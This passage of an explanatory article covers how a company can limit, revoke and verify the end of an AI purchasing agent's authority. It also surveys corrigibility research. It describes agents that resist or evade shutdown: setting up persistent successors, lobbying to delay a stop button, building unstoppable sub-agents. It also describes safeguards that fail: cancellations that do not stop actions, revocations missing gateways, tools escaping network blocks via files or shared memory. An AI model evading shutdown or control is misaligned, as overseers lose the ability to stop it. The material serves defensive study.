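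AULA also lets the parties agree on a notice period, or on time to correct a breach, before a revocation takes effect. This protects a supplier from a sudden stop, but it could leave a misbehaving agent with authority for longer than the company wants. AULA is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. Its legal logic is more convincing than its prospects of wide adoption. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only prevent new contracts, so the company would still have Thursday's maintenance contract.

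### Limits to set before the agent signs

The company therefore has to control what the agent can promise. A spending cap may not do this. If the purchasing system counts only payments due during the week, and the first month's maintenance is due on signing, each 4,800-euro contract uses only 400 euros of the 10,000-euro cap. The agent could sign 25 of them, committing the company to 120,000 euros (25 × 4,800).

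The cap should cover commitments as well as payments:

amount used = money already paid + money the company can no longer avoid paying

A 12-month contract then uses 4,800 euros as soon as the agent signs, and the agent can sign only two. But the company can end up owing more than the price. A supplier's standard terms might make it liable for damage to a rented machine worth 8,000 euros, or for the supplier's legal costs without limit. The company needs a cap on total liability in the contract itself, because an internal cap doesn't restrict what a supplier can claim.

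A maximum contract length is easier to check. The company might allow contracts of up to one month and reject any that renew automatically. This would have blocked the maintenance contract, though it would also rule out discounts on annual contracts.

A break clause keeps the longer contract but lets the company leave early. Suppose the contract lets the company leave with one month's notice and no exit fee. If the company gives notice after m full months, it pays for m + 1 months. The supplier may charge more for this flexibility, so the table also shows a price of 450 euros a month:

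| When the company gives notice | No break clause, 400 a month | Break clause, 400 a month | Break clause, 450 a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As soon as the contract starts | 4,800 euros | 400 euros | 450 euros |
| After 3 months | 4,800 euros | 1,600 euros | 1,800 euros |
| After 6 months | 4,800 euros | 2,800 euros | 3,150 euros |
| Never | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros | 5,400 euros |

At the same price, the break clause saves up to 4,400 euros. At the higher price, a contract with the clause is still cheaper if the company gives notice within nine months. If the company will either leave immediately or stay all year, paying the higher price makes sense when the chance of leaving exceeds about 12 per cent (600 ÷ 4,950). The chance seems likely to be that high when no employee has read the contract.

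Without a break clause, the company may still end up paying less than 4,800 euros. If it refuses to continue, courts in many countries would award the supplier its loss instead of the full price. If each month's maintenance costs the supplier 250 euros, its loss is 150 euros a month, or 1,800 over the year. But the company would have to break its contract and perhaps go to court, and it couldn't be sure of the amount.

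A break clause saves the company money only if somebody uses it. Under the formula above, a contract with a one-month break clause uses 400 euros of the cap, which again lets the agent sign 25 of them. If the company gives notice on all of them immediately, it pays 10,000 euros. If nobody gives notice for three months, it pays 40,000. The company should therefore combine break clauses with a limit on contract length or on the number of contracts, and put the notice dates in an employee's calendar.

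The company can require an employee to countersign any commitment that lasts beyond Friday. The agent still finds the supplier and negotiates the terms. This adds little work if the agent mostly buys paper and toner. However, the company has to tell suppliers about the requirement, because a contract without the countersignature may still bind the company if the supplier has good reason to think that the agent can sign alone.

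The agent's first message to each supplier could state both limits: "This agent may place orders until Friday at 17:00. Contracts longer than one month need a manager's signature." Sending this on Monday is safer than sending a warning on Friday evening, by which time the supplier may already have accepted another order. With regular suppliers, the company can also agree that an order counts as the company's only if it carries a current approval number. The UNCITRAL model law gives effect to such agreements between the parties. If the company revokes the authority early, it needs a list of every supplier the agent contacted so that it can tell them all.

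### Permission to pay

A payment mandate is permission to take or send money under stated conditions. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, puts such permissions into a signed form that merchants and payment companies can check. In its first version, a user who wouldn't be present for the purchase could sign an "intent mandate" with a description of the goods and an expiry time. The user could also restrict the mandate to certain merchants or to refundable goods.

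An expiry of Friday at 17:00 would prevent the agent from using that mandate on Saturday, but the maintenance contract would remain in force. The supplier would invoice the company for the unpaid 400 euros, perhaps with interest, and the company would have to pay another way. The refund condition could be more useful than the expiry for purchases the company regrets, because it lets the company get out of the purchase itself.

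Still, a failed payment can be a useful warning. If the mandate had no end date, the company might pay for printer maintenance for years without anyone noticing. When a payment fails, the supplier complains, and somebody has to decide whether to keep the contract. This makes an expiring mandate reasonable for maintenance but risky for insurance, where a missed payment could end the cover.

### Smart contracts that nobody can stop

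With an ordinary contract, the company can withhold the money and argue about it later. A smart contract can remove this option. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, and it can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. If the program has no stop function and nobody can change it, even the people who wrote it can't prevent a payment.

Tornado Cash is a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Its developers had given up the ability to change some of its smart contracts, and those programs kept running after the US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022. In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these contracts weren't property that the Treasury could block under the law it had used, partly because nobody could control them.

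Suppose the purchasing agent puts 4,800 euros' worth of cryptocurrency into a smart contract that pays the maintenance supplier 400 a month. If the smart contract has no way to return the money, the company loses control of the full amount on Thursday. All 12 payments pass their effect frontier that day, although the last one is almost a year away. If the agent instead permits the smart contract to collect 400 a month from the company's own account, the company can usually cancel that permission or move the money elsewhere.

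The legal position may differ from what the program does. UNCITRAL's guide says that the code sometimes contains the terms of a contract but often only carries out terms written elsewhere. If those terms include a break clause and the code doesn't, the program will keep paying after the company has validly ended the contract. A court can order the supplier to repay the money, but this is of little use if the supplier is anonymous or has disappeared. The model law also recognises contracts written entirely in code, so the company can't escape one just because none of its employees could read it.

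The company should therefore check for an end date and a stop function before depositing any money. Depositing one month's payment at a time would reduce the amount at risk from 4,800 euros to 400. A sensible default would be to forbid the agent from using smart contracts that nobody can stop, since a company can buy almost all office supplies another way.

### The company's interest and the supplier's

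The supplier might object to many of these protections. It may want a smart contract without a stop function because the customer then can't back out. If the supplier has hired an engineer and turned away another customer, and the customer then uses a break clause, the supplier is left with a loss it did nothing to cause.

There is a good argument for making the company bear most of this risk. It chose the agent, wrote the instructions and could have set a one-month limit on Monday, while the supplier could do none of this. A two-person repair firm can't investigate every customer's software. If the law required that, the firm would probably raise its prices or refuse to deal with agents. UNCITRAL's guide also starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

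The argument is much weaker when the supplier knows that something is wrong. A supplier might hide text on its website to steer visiting agents to the 12-month contract, or keep accepting orders after the company has told it about the deadline. In either case, it can't reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Between these extremes are suppliers that could easily have checked the agent's authority and didn't. If such checks come to take a fraction of a second, courts may start to treat a failure to check as unreasonable, at least for large contracts. This would be fair to a large online retailer but could be hard on the repair firm if it had to buy special software.

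The law already gives people more protection than companies that use programs. Under the new Mauritian act, a person who makes a typing error while dealing with another party's automated system can withdraw the mistaken part if the system gave no chance to correct it. The person must report the error as soon as possible and must not have benefited from the goods or services. The American act of 1999 has a similar rule. Neither rule helps the purchasing company, because its own program made the choice.

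A fair break clause can divide the risk more precisely than these general rules. Suppose the supplier spends 300 euros on spare parts for the company's printers. The contract could let the company leave with one month's notice if it also pays for any parts the supplier can't use elsewhere. If the company gave notice immediately, it would pay at most 700 euros instead of 4,800, and the supplier would recover what it had spent in reliance on the agent's signature.

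## Ending the authority and checking that nothing remains

A break clause deals with the maintenance contract, but the company still has to shut down everything else the purchasing agent started. Switching the agent off first can trigger a new purchase. Suppose the agent has set up a small program to keep the office from running out of paper, and sends it a signal every ten minutes. If three signals in a row fail to arrive, the program treats the agent as crashed and places an emergency order for 900 euros' worth of paper. If the company switches the agent off at 17:00, the program will place that order by about 17:30.

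A heartbeat credential ends access when a regular signal stops, but a program can also be set to start an action when the signal stops. *Safe AI Evaluation* therefore recommends disabling such triggers before stopping the agent. If the agent's work keeps an essential service running, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

### The order of the steps

Together with the protocol that Zhu and Wang propose, this gives a shutdown procedure in six steps:

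1. Disable anything that starts when the agent falls silent. This comes first because later steps can silence the agent too, for example by removing the access it uses to send its signal.
2. Stop new grants. The company records that the grant has ended, and the credential service refuses to issue, renew, pass on or enlarge any authority under it. If the company cancelled work before doing this, the agents could start replacements.
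3. Install fences. A fence is a barrier at the service that carries out an effect, and it refuses later requests that rely on the ended grant. The sub-agent can place orders with the credential it already has, so stopping new grants doesn't stop it.
4. Cancel running and scheduled work. Some cancellations will come too late, but orders that rely on the ended grant will then fail at the fence.
5. Account for messages in transit, which may not appear in any system's list of work.
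6. Have an independent party check the result.

The company needs its inventory for most of these steps. *Safe AI Evaluation* points out that if the records are incomplete, a shutdown may also have to interrupt unrelated work.

In an emergency, the company may not have time to look for silence triggers. If the agent is spending money on fraudulent orders, the company should immediately put a fence at the ordering system. The fence also blocks an emergency paper order if that order relies on the agent's grant, but not if it runs under its own service account. *Safe AI Evaluation* likewise advises against delaying an urgent stop for verification, which can be done afterwards.

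### The seconds between the decision and the fence

A fence has to recognise which requests rely on the ended grant. Zhu and Wang number successive versions of each grant for this purpose. Suppose the company's purchasing grant is at version 12, and the company revokes it early, on Wednesday at 11:00:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:00:00 | The company retires version 12 and fixes the list of systems to check and messages to trace |
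| 11:00:02 | The ordering system accepts a 120-euro order under version 12 |
| 11:00:04 | The ordering system installs a fence against version 12 |
| 11:00:05 | The ordering system refuses a 90-euro order under version 12 |

The 120-euro order stands because the ordering system accepted it before installing the fence. The system determines this from the sequence of entries in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the company's. Once the fence is up, the system has to issue a receipt for the order. The shutdown isn't complete without that receipt, because nobody could otherwise distinguish an order accepted before the fence was installed from one that got past it.

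If the deadline is known in advance, such as Friday at 17:00, the company can avoid most of this gap by setting the fence to take effect then.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. In the most important ones, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began. The controller asked it to cancel, and the worker acknowledged the request but then attempted the action anyway:

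| What the controller did | Runs | Late action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled the work | 2 | accepted in both |
| Cancelled the work and ended the grant | 1 | accepted |
| Cancelled the work, ended the grant and installed a fence | 2 | refused in both |
| The same, then reloaded the records after a restart | 1 | refused |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the old records | 1 | refused |

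All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified, and only the runs with a fence blocked the late action. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records they had altered to test it. However, Zhu and Wang designed both the protocol and the cases, and used no real outside services. The tests show that the program follows its design, but a supplier's system might not support a fence.

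### Removing the agent's identity

Revoking an agent's access leaves its identity in place. A purchasing agent may still have an account name, an owner and membership in a "buyers" group. If somebody later gives it a new credential to compare prices, the group membership may let it buy again.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation standards body, argues that when a company retires an agent or suspects that an attacker controls it, the company should delete the agent's identity in every connected system, not just revoke its current credentials. Many companies already do this for employees with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and deleting accounts across services. An experimental extension would cover agents too, so that one delete command would remove an agent and its access rights everywhere.

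South calls the result a guarantee, which is too strong because the command reaches only connected systems. An account that the agent opened at a supplier may not be connected.

At the end of a normal week the company will probably want to keep the identity, because the same agent may get a new grant on Monday. Before removing an identity permanently, the company should find the jobs and files that belong to it and decide who takes them over. It should also keep the logs, because without them nobody can find out later what the deleted agent did.

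### Cancellation receipts

A confirmed cancellation does not prove that work has stopped, though it is perhaps the most natural sign of it. Khan tested cancellation in six open-source agent frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each test used a tiny workflow with an action that wrote to a log when it took effect. In all six, Khan could cancel a run, see the cancellation confirmed, and then see the action take effect.

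Whether the stop worked often depended on how the tool was programmed. LangGraph and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks all stopped an action that the program could interrupt, but they failed to stop the same action when it ran on a separate thread, a line of execution that continues until it finishes. The person who presses the stop button usually doesn't know which kind of tool is running.

Time limits were no more reliable. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the action took effect anyway. The OpenAI framework avoided the problem for some tools it couldn't interrupt by rejecting time limits on them. This is inconvenient, but developers at least learn that those tools can't be interrupted.

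Khan also examined approval pauses, in which a run waits for a person to allow or reject an action. Five of the six frameworks offer a pause before an action, while CrewAI collects feedback only afterwards. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch of the workflow, so an action on a parallel branch could take effect during the pause, and a person could reject something that had already happened.

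In a larger test of this gap, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval request. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch.

Khan tested whether language models trigger the problem by running four models 300 times each in LangGraph, on three tasks prone to it. The sensitive action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. In all 215, the model had requested the sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same turn.

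The 18 per cent rate applies to those tasks and to models that are no longer current. On a standard customer-service benchmark, models mostly carried out sensitive actions one at a time, and none of the 71 batches containing a sensitive action also included a harmless lookup. But this is only how these models tend to behave, and a newer model that does more in parallel could trigger the gap more often.

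Khan's remedy is an external gate called SoundGate, which allows or blocks each action just before it would take effect. The gate holds actions that await approval, records rejections, and refuses duplicates and anything from a cancelled run. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs had an effect during the pause. The gate took about a millisecond per action.

The gate doesn't stop the program behind an action. After a cancellation, a tool may keep calculating for another minute, but the gate will refuse the order it then tries to place. This is good enough for the purchasing company, since a program that can't buy anything uses only a little computing time.

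If the agent has used outside services, the fact that its process has exited shows even less about whether anything remains than a cancellation receipt does. For example, a supplier may still be holding goods that the agent reserved.

### Revoked tokens

A company with many tools may place a gateway in front of each one to decide which agents can use it. Gateways often keep their own copies of agents' access rights so that they don't have to ask the issuer about every call. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation to these gateways into six stages:

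1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system puts a message about it in a queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts to refuse calls and confirms this.
6. No effect gets through any gateway during a set period.

An administrator may see "revoked" on a screen after any of the first four stages, when some gateways may still be accepting calls.

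To measure the consequences, the researchers built a network of 16 cloud machines with eight gateways. Two receivers passed revocations on to four gateways each. They then blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the issuer's records showed a successful delivery.

The researchers sent 225 calls through the gateways after each revocation. All 112 calls sent to the four cut-off gateways took effect, and the other gateways refused the remaining 113. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of machines. No calls took effect with normal delivery or once the connection was working again. The proportion of calls that took effect was determined by how many the researchers had assigned to the cut-off gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

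A further test used a live agent, based on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, which could react to each refusal or success. The researchers revoked its access just after its first tool call, in ten tasks that they ran twice:

| | Later calls | Calls allowed | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revocation reached the gateways | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Revocation stopped at the receiver | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, perhaps because it soon gave up. It rarely completed its tasks in any version of the test, so the numbers would probably differ for a stronger model.

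Confirmation from every gateway is not enough to establish completion. Liu and colleagues compared rules for judging completion on eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. Treating storage by the receiver as completion gave the wrong answer in seven cases. Waiting for every gateway to confirm gave the wrong answer in five, because an effect had already occurred, evidence about effects was missing or the observation period was still open. Their own rule, which required all six stages, was right in all eight. They had used the same cases to test the program, so the results demonstrate the rule but don't test it independently.

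### Requests that have already passed the check

A service that has applied a revocation may still carry out a request it authorised earlier. Santos-Grueiro studied this with EffectBound, a method for deciding whether a service's controls make it possible to report truthfully that authority has ended. EffectBound follows a request from authorisation to effect and looks for anything that could still cause an unwanted effect after the service has reported success.

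The study covered GitHub; Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines; and two messaging systems, NATS and Kafka. In each trial, Santos-Grueiro held up some work at a chosen moment, changed the situation and then let the work continue:

| System | What had happened before the effect | Unwanted effects | Repair | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | a reviewer approved one version of some code, and the code then changed | 25 of 25 | accept only the approved version | 0 of 25 |
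| Kubernetes | an object passed a check, and another program then changed it | 25 of 25 | check the final object | 0 of 25 |
| Kubernetes | the service permitted a request, and the administrator then deleted the permission | 30 of 30 | check again before saving | 0 of 30 |
| NATS | the service delivered one authorised request twice | 10 of 10 | give each request an identifier | 0 of 10 |
| NATS | the service deleted stored messages after delivering one to a program | 30 of 30 | wait for the program to finish | 0 of 30 |
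| Kafka | the service reported that it had deleted a permission | 10 of 10 | block new use and wait for earlier requests | 0 of 10 |

The rates are high because each trial used the worst possible timing. In ordinary use, most requests would finish long before anyone revoked the permission.

Kafka shows how an apparently thorough repair can fail. It runs on several servers, called brokers. After Kafka reported that a permission had been deleted, a broker that hadn't yet received the change still accepted a write. Santos-Grueiro first fixed this by waiting until every broker had applied the deletion. This achieved future-use closure, because no broker would then authorise a new request. But when he paused a request that had already passed its check, waited for all the brokers to confirm the deletion, and then released the request, it still wrote its data.

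The final repair, Effect Fence, gives each request a lease when the broker authorises it, and the request keeps that lease until it has written its data. To revoke a permission, the fence refuses new leases under it and reports success only after the existing ones have ended. In the purchasing case, the ordering system would stop accepting orders from the agent, finish any order it was already processing, and then confirm that the agent's authority had ended.

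In the test installation, the full repair reduced the number of messages Kafka handled by 15 to 19 per cent. Once the brokers' status was up to date, the fence typically took about 19 milliseconds after the deletion to confirm success. A request that hangs would delay the confirmation, but requests under other permissions could continue in the meantime. The repair covers one kind of write on a fixed set of brokers, so a company that installed it couldn't assume that all of Kafka was safe.

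An alternative is to check the authority again at the moment of effect, as CommitGate does. This can stop an unwanted order without waiting for it to finish, but a fence suits work that won't reach another check.

### Two empty queues

The NATS trial with deleted messages also shows why an empty queue is weak evidence that nothing remains. NATS correctly reported no stored messages and none waiting for acknowledgement, but these counts covered only what was inside NATS. It had already delivered one message to a program, which then published a new record elsewhere.

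Messages in transit escape such counts as well. Suppose the company's order service passes orders to a supplier's gateway. By 16:59 on Friday it has sent orders 39 and 40, and the gateway has acknowledged both. Then this happens:

| Time | Event | Order service's outgoing queue | Supplier's incoming queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17:00:01 | The order service sends order 41, for 180 euros of toner | empty | empty |
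| 17:00:02 | The administrator checks the order service | empty | empty |
| 17:00:03 | The administrator checks the supplier's gateway | empty | empty |
| 17:00:05 | Order 41 arrives | empty | order 41 |

Both services answered correctly, but an administrator who concludes at 17:00:03 that nothing is left will be wrong, because toner will still be delivered. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because a message on a slow connection can take longer to arrive than the administrator is willing to wait.

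Zhu and Wang's matching of messages with receipts exposes the missing order. At 17:00:03 it looks like this:

sent = {39, 40, 41}

receipts = {39, 40}

sent without a receipt = {41}

The administrator now knows that order 41 is still on its way, so they can't declare the work finished. The order needs a final receipt showing that the gateway accepted it, that a fence refused it, or that it expired under a deadline the system enforces. Even if the gateway accepted it, the work isn't finished, because the order is then part of the supplier's work and has to be checked there.

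Comparing message identifiers catches errors that comparing totals can miss. If the order service sends three messages, and the network delivers order 40 twice and delays order 41, the gateway still counts three arrivals. The identifiers show that order 40 arrived twice and order 41 is missing.

This is a version of termination detection, an old problem in computing of how to tell whether a computation spread over several machines has finished. All the machines can be idle while a message that will restart the work is still on its way to one of them. Dijkstra and Scholten, and later Mattern, developed methods that track messages as well as machines. Zhu and Wang apply the same idea to one grant instead of the whole system. They also have to track timers, credentials and reservations, which they can't find by matching sent messages with received ones.

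### Ended, not ended, cannot tell

After these checks, the company needs a verdict. Zhu and Wang allow three: the authority has ended, it hasn't ended, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. They apply them in this order:

1. If anyone finds something that can still act under the old grant, the verdict is "not ended", even if other evidence is missing.
2. Otherwise, if any system hasn't answered, any record is out of date or two records conflict, the verdict is "cannot tell".
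3. The verdict is "ended" only if every listed system has a working fence, every message has a final receipt, and all remaining work has stopped or has new authority of its own.

At 17:05 on Friday the purchasing company's list might look like this:

| Item | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-agent's credential | every service that accepts it has confirmed its fence | ended |
| Monday order | the old job is gone, and the office manager has authorised a new one | ended |
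| Toner webhook | the supplier's system still lists it, under the old grant | not ended |
| Cancelled order at another supplier | no reply to the cancellation | cannot tell |

The verdict for the whole grant is "not ended". If the company removes the webhook, the verdict becomes "cannot tell" until the other supplier replies. The maintenance contract doesn't prevent a verdict of "ended" in this scheme, because the company committed to it before the fence. It goes into the record as an earlier commitment, along with the money the company will owe.

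An effect whose status is "cannot tell" must never be marked "ended" because of a timeout. Suppose the supplier hasn't replied to the cancellation by 18:05. Its system may have cancelled the order and crashed before replying, or the cancellation may never have arrived, in which case the goods will leave the warehouse on Monday. The company gets no reply in either case, and waiting another hour won't tell it which happened.

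An expiry enforced by the service differs from a timeout on the company's side. If the supplier's system deletes unconfirmed orders at 18:00 and the company has good evidence of this rule, it can rely on the rule after allowing for clock error. The company also has to check that the order was still unconfirmed at that time, since the rule wouldn't delete a confirmed one.

The three verdicts can be inconvenient. An administrator may have to leave a shutdown open all weekend because one small supplier doesn't answer email. The company should telephone the supplier about a 50,000-euro order, but it may reasonably decide that a 180-euro toner order isn't worth more effort. In that case, it should record that it accepted the risk and leave the verdict unchanged, so that nobody later mistakes the decision for evidence.

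Later evidence shouldn't erase an earlier failure. In Liu and colleagues' system, if an effect gets through after the revocation, the verdict stays "violated" even if the missing gateway confirms a minute later. The company still needs to know about the order that went through in between.

### Who should check

The program that carried out the shutdown shouldn't be the only one that checks it. If the Monday order has dropped off that program's list, the program won't cancel the order, and its own check won't detect the omission. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends an independent verifier, with criteria and records that neither the agents nor the shutdown program can change.

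The verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. This is usually much easier than the agent's original work. An employee can see that the agent's process is still running without understanding how the agent chose a toner supplier.

The verifier can also test the controls, for example by sending an order under the old grant to see whether the ordering system refuses it. If the control fails, the test will place a real order, so it should use a very cheap item and an order the company can cancel. A refusal proves only that this route is closed, and the verifier would need to repeat the test if the ordering system's configuration changed.

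*Safe AI Evaluation* also recommends reviewing saved notes and other stored state before restarting anything that will use them. Reviewing the places where agents can leave new notes also seems wise, given the message boards in OpenAI's 2026 incident.

### The checkpoint that every method needs

All these methods rely on every effect passing through a checkpoint that the company knows about and controls, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. For example, a fence at the ordering system stops only orders that go through that system.

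Suppose the purchasing agent has also used a web browser with a saved login for a stationery shop. On Friday the company ends the grant, installs its fences, matches every message and gets confirmation from every system on its list. The independent verifier finds no error, and the verdict is "ended". On Saturday a sub-agent that the company didn't know about logs in to the shop and buys chairs for 700 euros. South warns that agents that operate a browser this way bypass the authorisation controls that companies build into the interfaces between programs.

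If the company has listed a service but can't inspect it, the verdict is "cannot tell". This is frustrating but safe, because somebody knows where to look. The verdict can be a false "ended" when a service is missing from the list, and no calculation based on the list can detect that mistake.

Experts can miss a route too. Santos-Grueiro's first analysis of Kafka missed one. EffectBound's computer-checked proofs confirm that its conclusions follow from its description of a service, but they can't confirm that the description includes every route. Zhu and Wang's proof has the same limit.

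The company can make the assumption more reliable by blocking other routes. Khan first connected each tool to SoundGate with a small piece of code. A tool that a developer forgets to connect still works normally, so nobody notices that it bypasses the gate. Khan then configured the operating system so that tools could reach only the gate over the network. A forgotten tool now fails the first time it tries to reach an outside service, so somebody is likely to find the mistake.

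A tool blocked from the network could still send an order through another program, for example by writing it to a shared folder that the other program reads. In Khan's tests, a tool restricted only by the network block got around it in all three ways tried: through a file, a local connection to another program and shared memory. Additional operating-system rules blocked all three. Khan's protection still depends on the operating system and the gate working correctly, and on nobody giving the tool another way out.

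A complete block would also stop the purchasing company's agent from comparing prices on suppliers' websites. The company could use a separate program with no saved logins to fetch the pages and pass the text to the agent. The stationery shop's password needs changing on Friday in any case, because the agent may have copied it.

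## Agents that have a reason to make their influence last

Leaving the sub-agent running to buy chairs on Saturday may have been an oversight. But an agent can also have a reason to leave something running, if continuing the work serves its goal better. Its best options would then be the routes missing from the company's list. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident arranged for information to reach others after they themselves had stopped, though it isn't clear that they had any such goal.

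### What the objective counts

Suppose the purchasing agent scores one point for every euro it saves the company, and always chooses the option with the highest expected score. On Friday at 16:00 it has time for one of three things:

- It can finish comparing printer prices, which saves 50 euros by 17:00.
- It can set up a successor, a program that looks for cheaper supplies and saves 10 euros a week for a year, starting next week.
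- It can finish the comparison carelessly, using a quick program that it doesn't switch off. This saves 52 euros by 17:00, but the program then orders samples for 30 euros a week.

| Option | By 17:00 | In the following year | Score if everything counts | Score if counting stops at 17:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Set up a successor | 0 | 520 | 520 | 0 |
| Finish carelessly | 52 | −1,560 | −1,508 | 52 |

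If everything counts, the agent sets up the successor. The company might be glad of the 520 euros, but it had decided that the agent's authority would end on Friday, and the agent has a reason to get around that decision.

If nothing after 17:00 counts toward the agent's score, the successor is worth nothing to it and the motive disappears. But the agent now finishes carelessly, because the 1,560 euros of unwanted samples don't affect its score. Without the extra 2 euros, it would be indifferent between the careful and the careless option, and it would leave the program on if switching it off took even a minute of useful time.

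Giving less weight to later savings weakens the motive but doesn't remove it. If each week's savings count for a fraction γ of the previous week's, the successor is worth about 10γ/(1 − γ) points. At γ = 0.9 that is 90 points, which is still more than the 50 points for finishing. The agent prefers to finish only if γ is below about 0.83.

The company could instead ignore later gains and count later harm. The agent would then have a reason to clean up, but it might also leave a guard program behind to prevent harm from other causes. To avoid this, the objective has to count only harm the agent caused, and somebody has to define which harm qualifies.

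### A requirement for sub-agents and successors

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. The paper studies the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause a press. It should create only sub-agents and successors that also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

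A promising design, called utility indifference, fails the requirement on sub-agents. The agent has a normal score and a separate score for behaving well after a press. If someone presses the button, the agent also receives a correction:

correction = expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown score with a press

The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. Now suppose it is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines stop safely on command takes slightly more work. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

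| | Machines that stop on command | Machines that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal score | 100 | 101 |
| Shutdown score after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 100 | 1,000,101 |
| Total after a press | 100 | 101 |

The correction compensates the agent for the damage as well as for the shutdown, so the agent builds machines that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so no matter how small the advantage or how large the damage.

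They also reject the opposite extreme, an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour at any cost. Such an agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It is also not obvious what shutting down means when a building is half finished. Dropping control of the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart would keep some of the agent running for hours or days.

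In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) avoids the trade-off in the table by giving the agent five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting impact and doing the task. One extra point for the task can't outweigh a safety score. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents, with a limited probability of failure if the agent has learned the scores imperfectly. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, but shows that a check over a limited number of steps is feasible.

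*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the agent's goal itself. The agent can refuse shutdown or any other change to its goal without using time or resources, so it has no reason to spend them on another way of preventing one. Each action earns an immediate reward equal to its predicted value for the original goal if the agent refused all changes. A small bonus for accepting changes makes accepting them the better choice. In a simulated grid, the agent walks straight to its target and accepts a shutdown request on the way, instead of making a detour to disable the requests.

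This agent considers only its immediate reward, but that reward is based on a prediction that includes later outcomes. If the purchasing agent's original goal counts everything, setting up the successor still earns 520 points. Hudson therefore adds a further condition, recursive corrigibility, under which the only agents the goal may encourage the agent to create are ones that meet the same condition. The definition assumes that we already know which actions create the wrong kind of agent.

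In practice, somebody has to identify those actions. A sub-agent that can receive commands is the easy case. The Monday order can't respond to a shutdown command because it is an entry in a scheduler, and the maintenance contract isn't a program. An agent could satisfy a rule about sub-agents and still leave both in effect.

### A second line at the car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory and usually makes ten cars in each time step. A petrol car scores 2 points and an electric car 1. The public turns against petrol cars and presses a button, after which a petrol car scores −2. If the agent doesn't lobby, the public presses the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can instead make nine cars in a step and use its remaining capacity to lobby for a later press. It does this unless its design removes the incentive.

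Holtman removes it with a correction that compensates the agent for what it loses when people press the button. In the next test, the agent can build a second production line, run by a sub-agent, that makes only petrol cars. This line costs the same with or without a stop function.

| Design | Second line | Lobbying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | with a stop function | yes |
| Full correction | indifferent | no |
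| Full correction and a penalty | with a stop function | no |
| 90 per cent of the correction | with a stop function | some |

The uncorrected agent includes the stop function because it expects the button press and would otherwise incur losses afterwards. The full correction removes both this reason and the reason to lobby. Under Holtman's 90 per cent version, a little of this reason remains, and the agent does some lobbying.

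The penalty works better. It takes 10,000 points from the agent whenever an agent with the new goal couldn't score at least 5 points in total. An unstoppable line scores −20 per step, and the main line can make up only 10 of that with electric cars, leaving −10 per step. With Holtman's discount of 10 per cent per step, the total is about −100 over a long run, so the penalty applies. With a stop function, the total is about 80. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

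Even with the safe design, the second line makes another ten petrol cars after the press, because the stop signal takes one step to reach it. The agent could send the signal earlier, but before the press it plans roughly as if the press will never come.

The remedy fails if the second line makes only petrol engines, because the new goal subtracts points for finished petrol cars but not for engines. None of the four designs then has a reason to include a stop function, and the sub-agent can go on making engines for cars that nobody will build. The purchasing company would have the same problem if it penalised only spending after Friday, because a sub-agent can reserve goods without spending anything.

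Holtman suggests four ways to deal with such sub-agents:

- Rely on the agent's own interest. An agent that isn't sure what it will need later should want sub-agents that it can stop and redirect.
- Make the safe choice cheaper. If the parts on sale for building sub-agents come with stop functions, leaving the function out costs extra.
- Penalise any unstoppable sub-agent directly. This requires good definitions of "stopped" and of a sub-agent that the agent originally created.
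- Keep the agent's processes separate from other people's. If the agent pays for a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars, it isn't clear whether stopping means ending the payments or closing the club. Property rights could mark the boundary.

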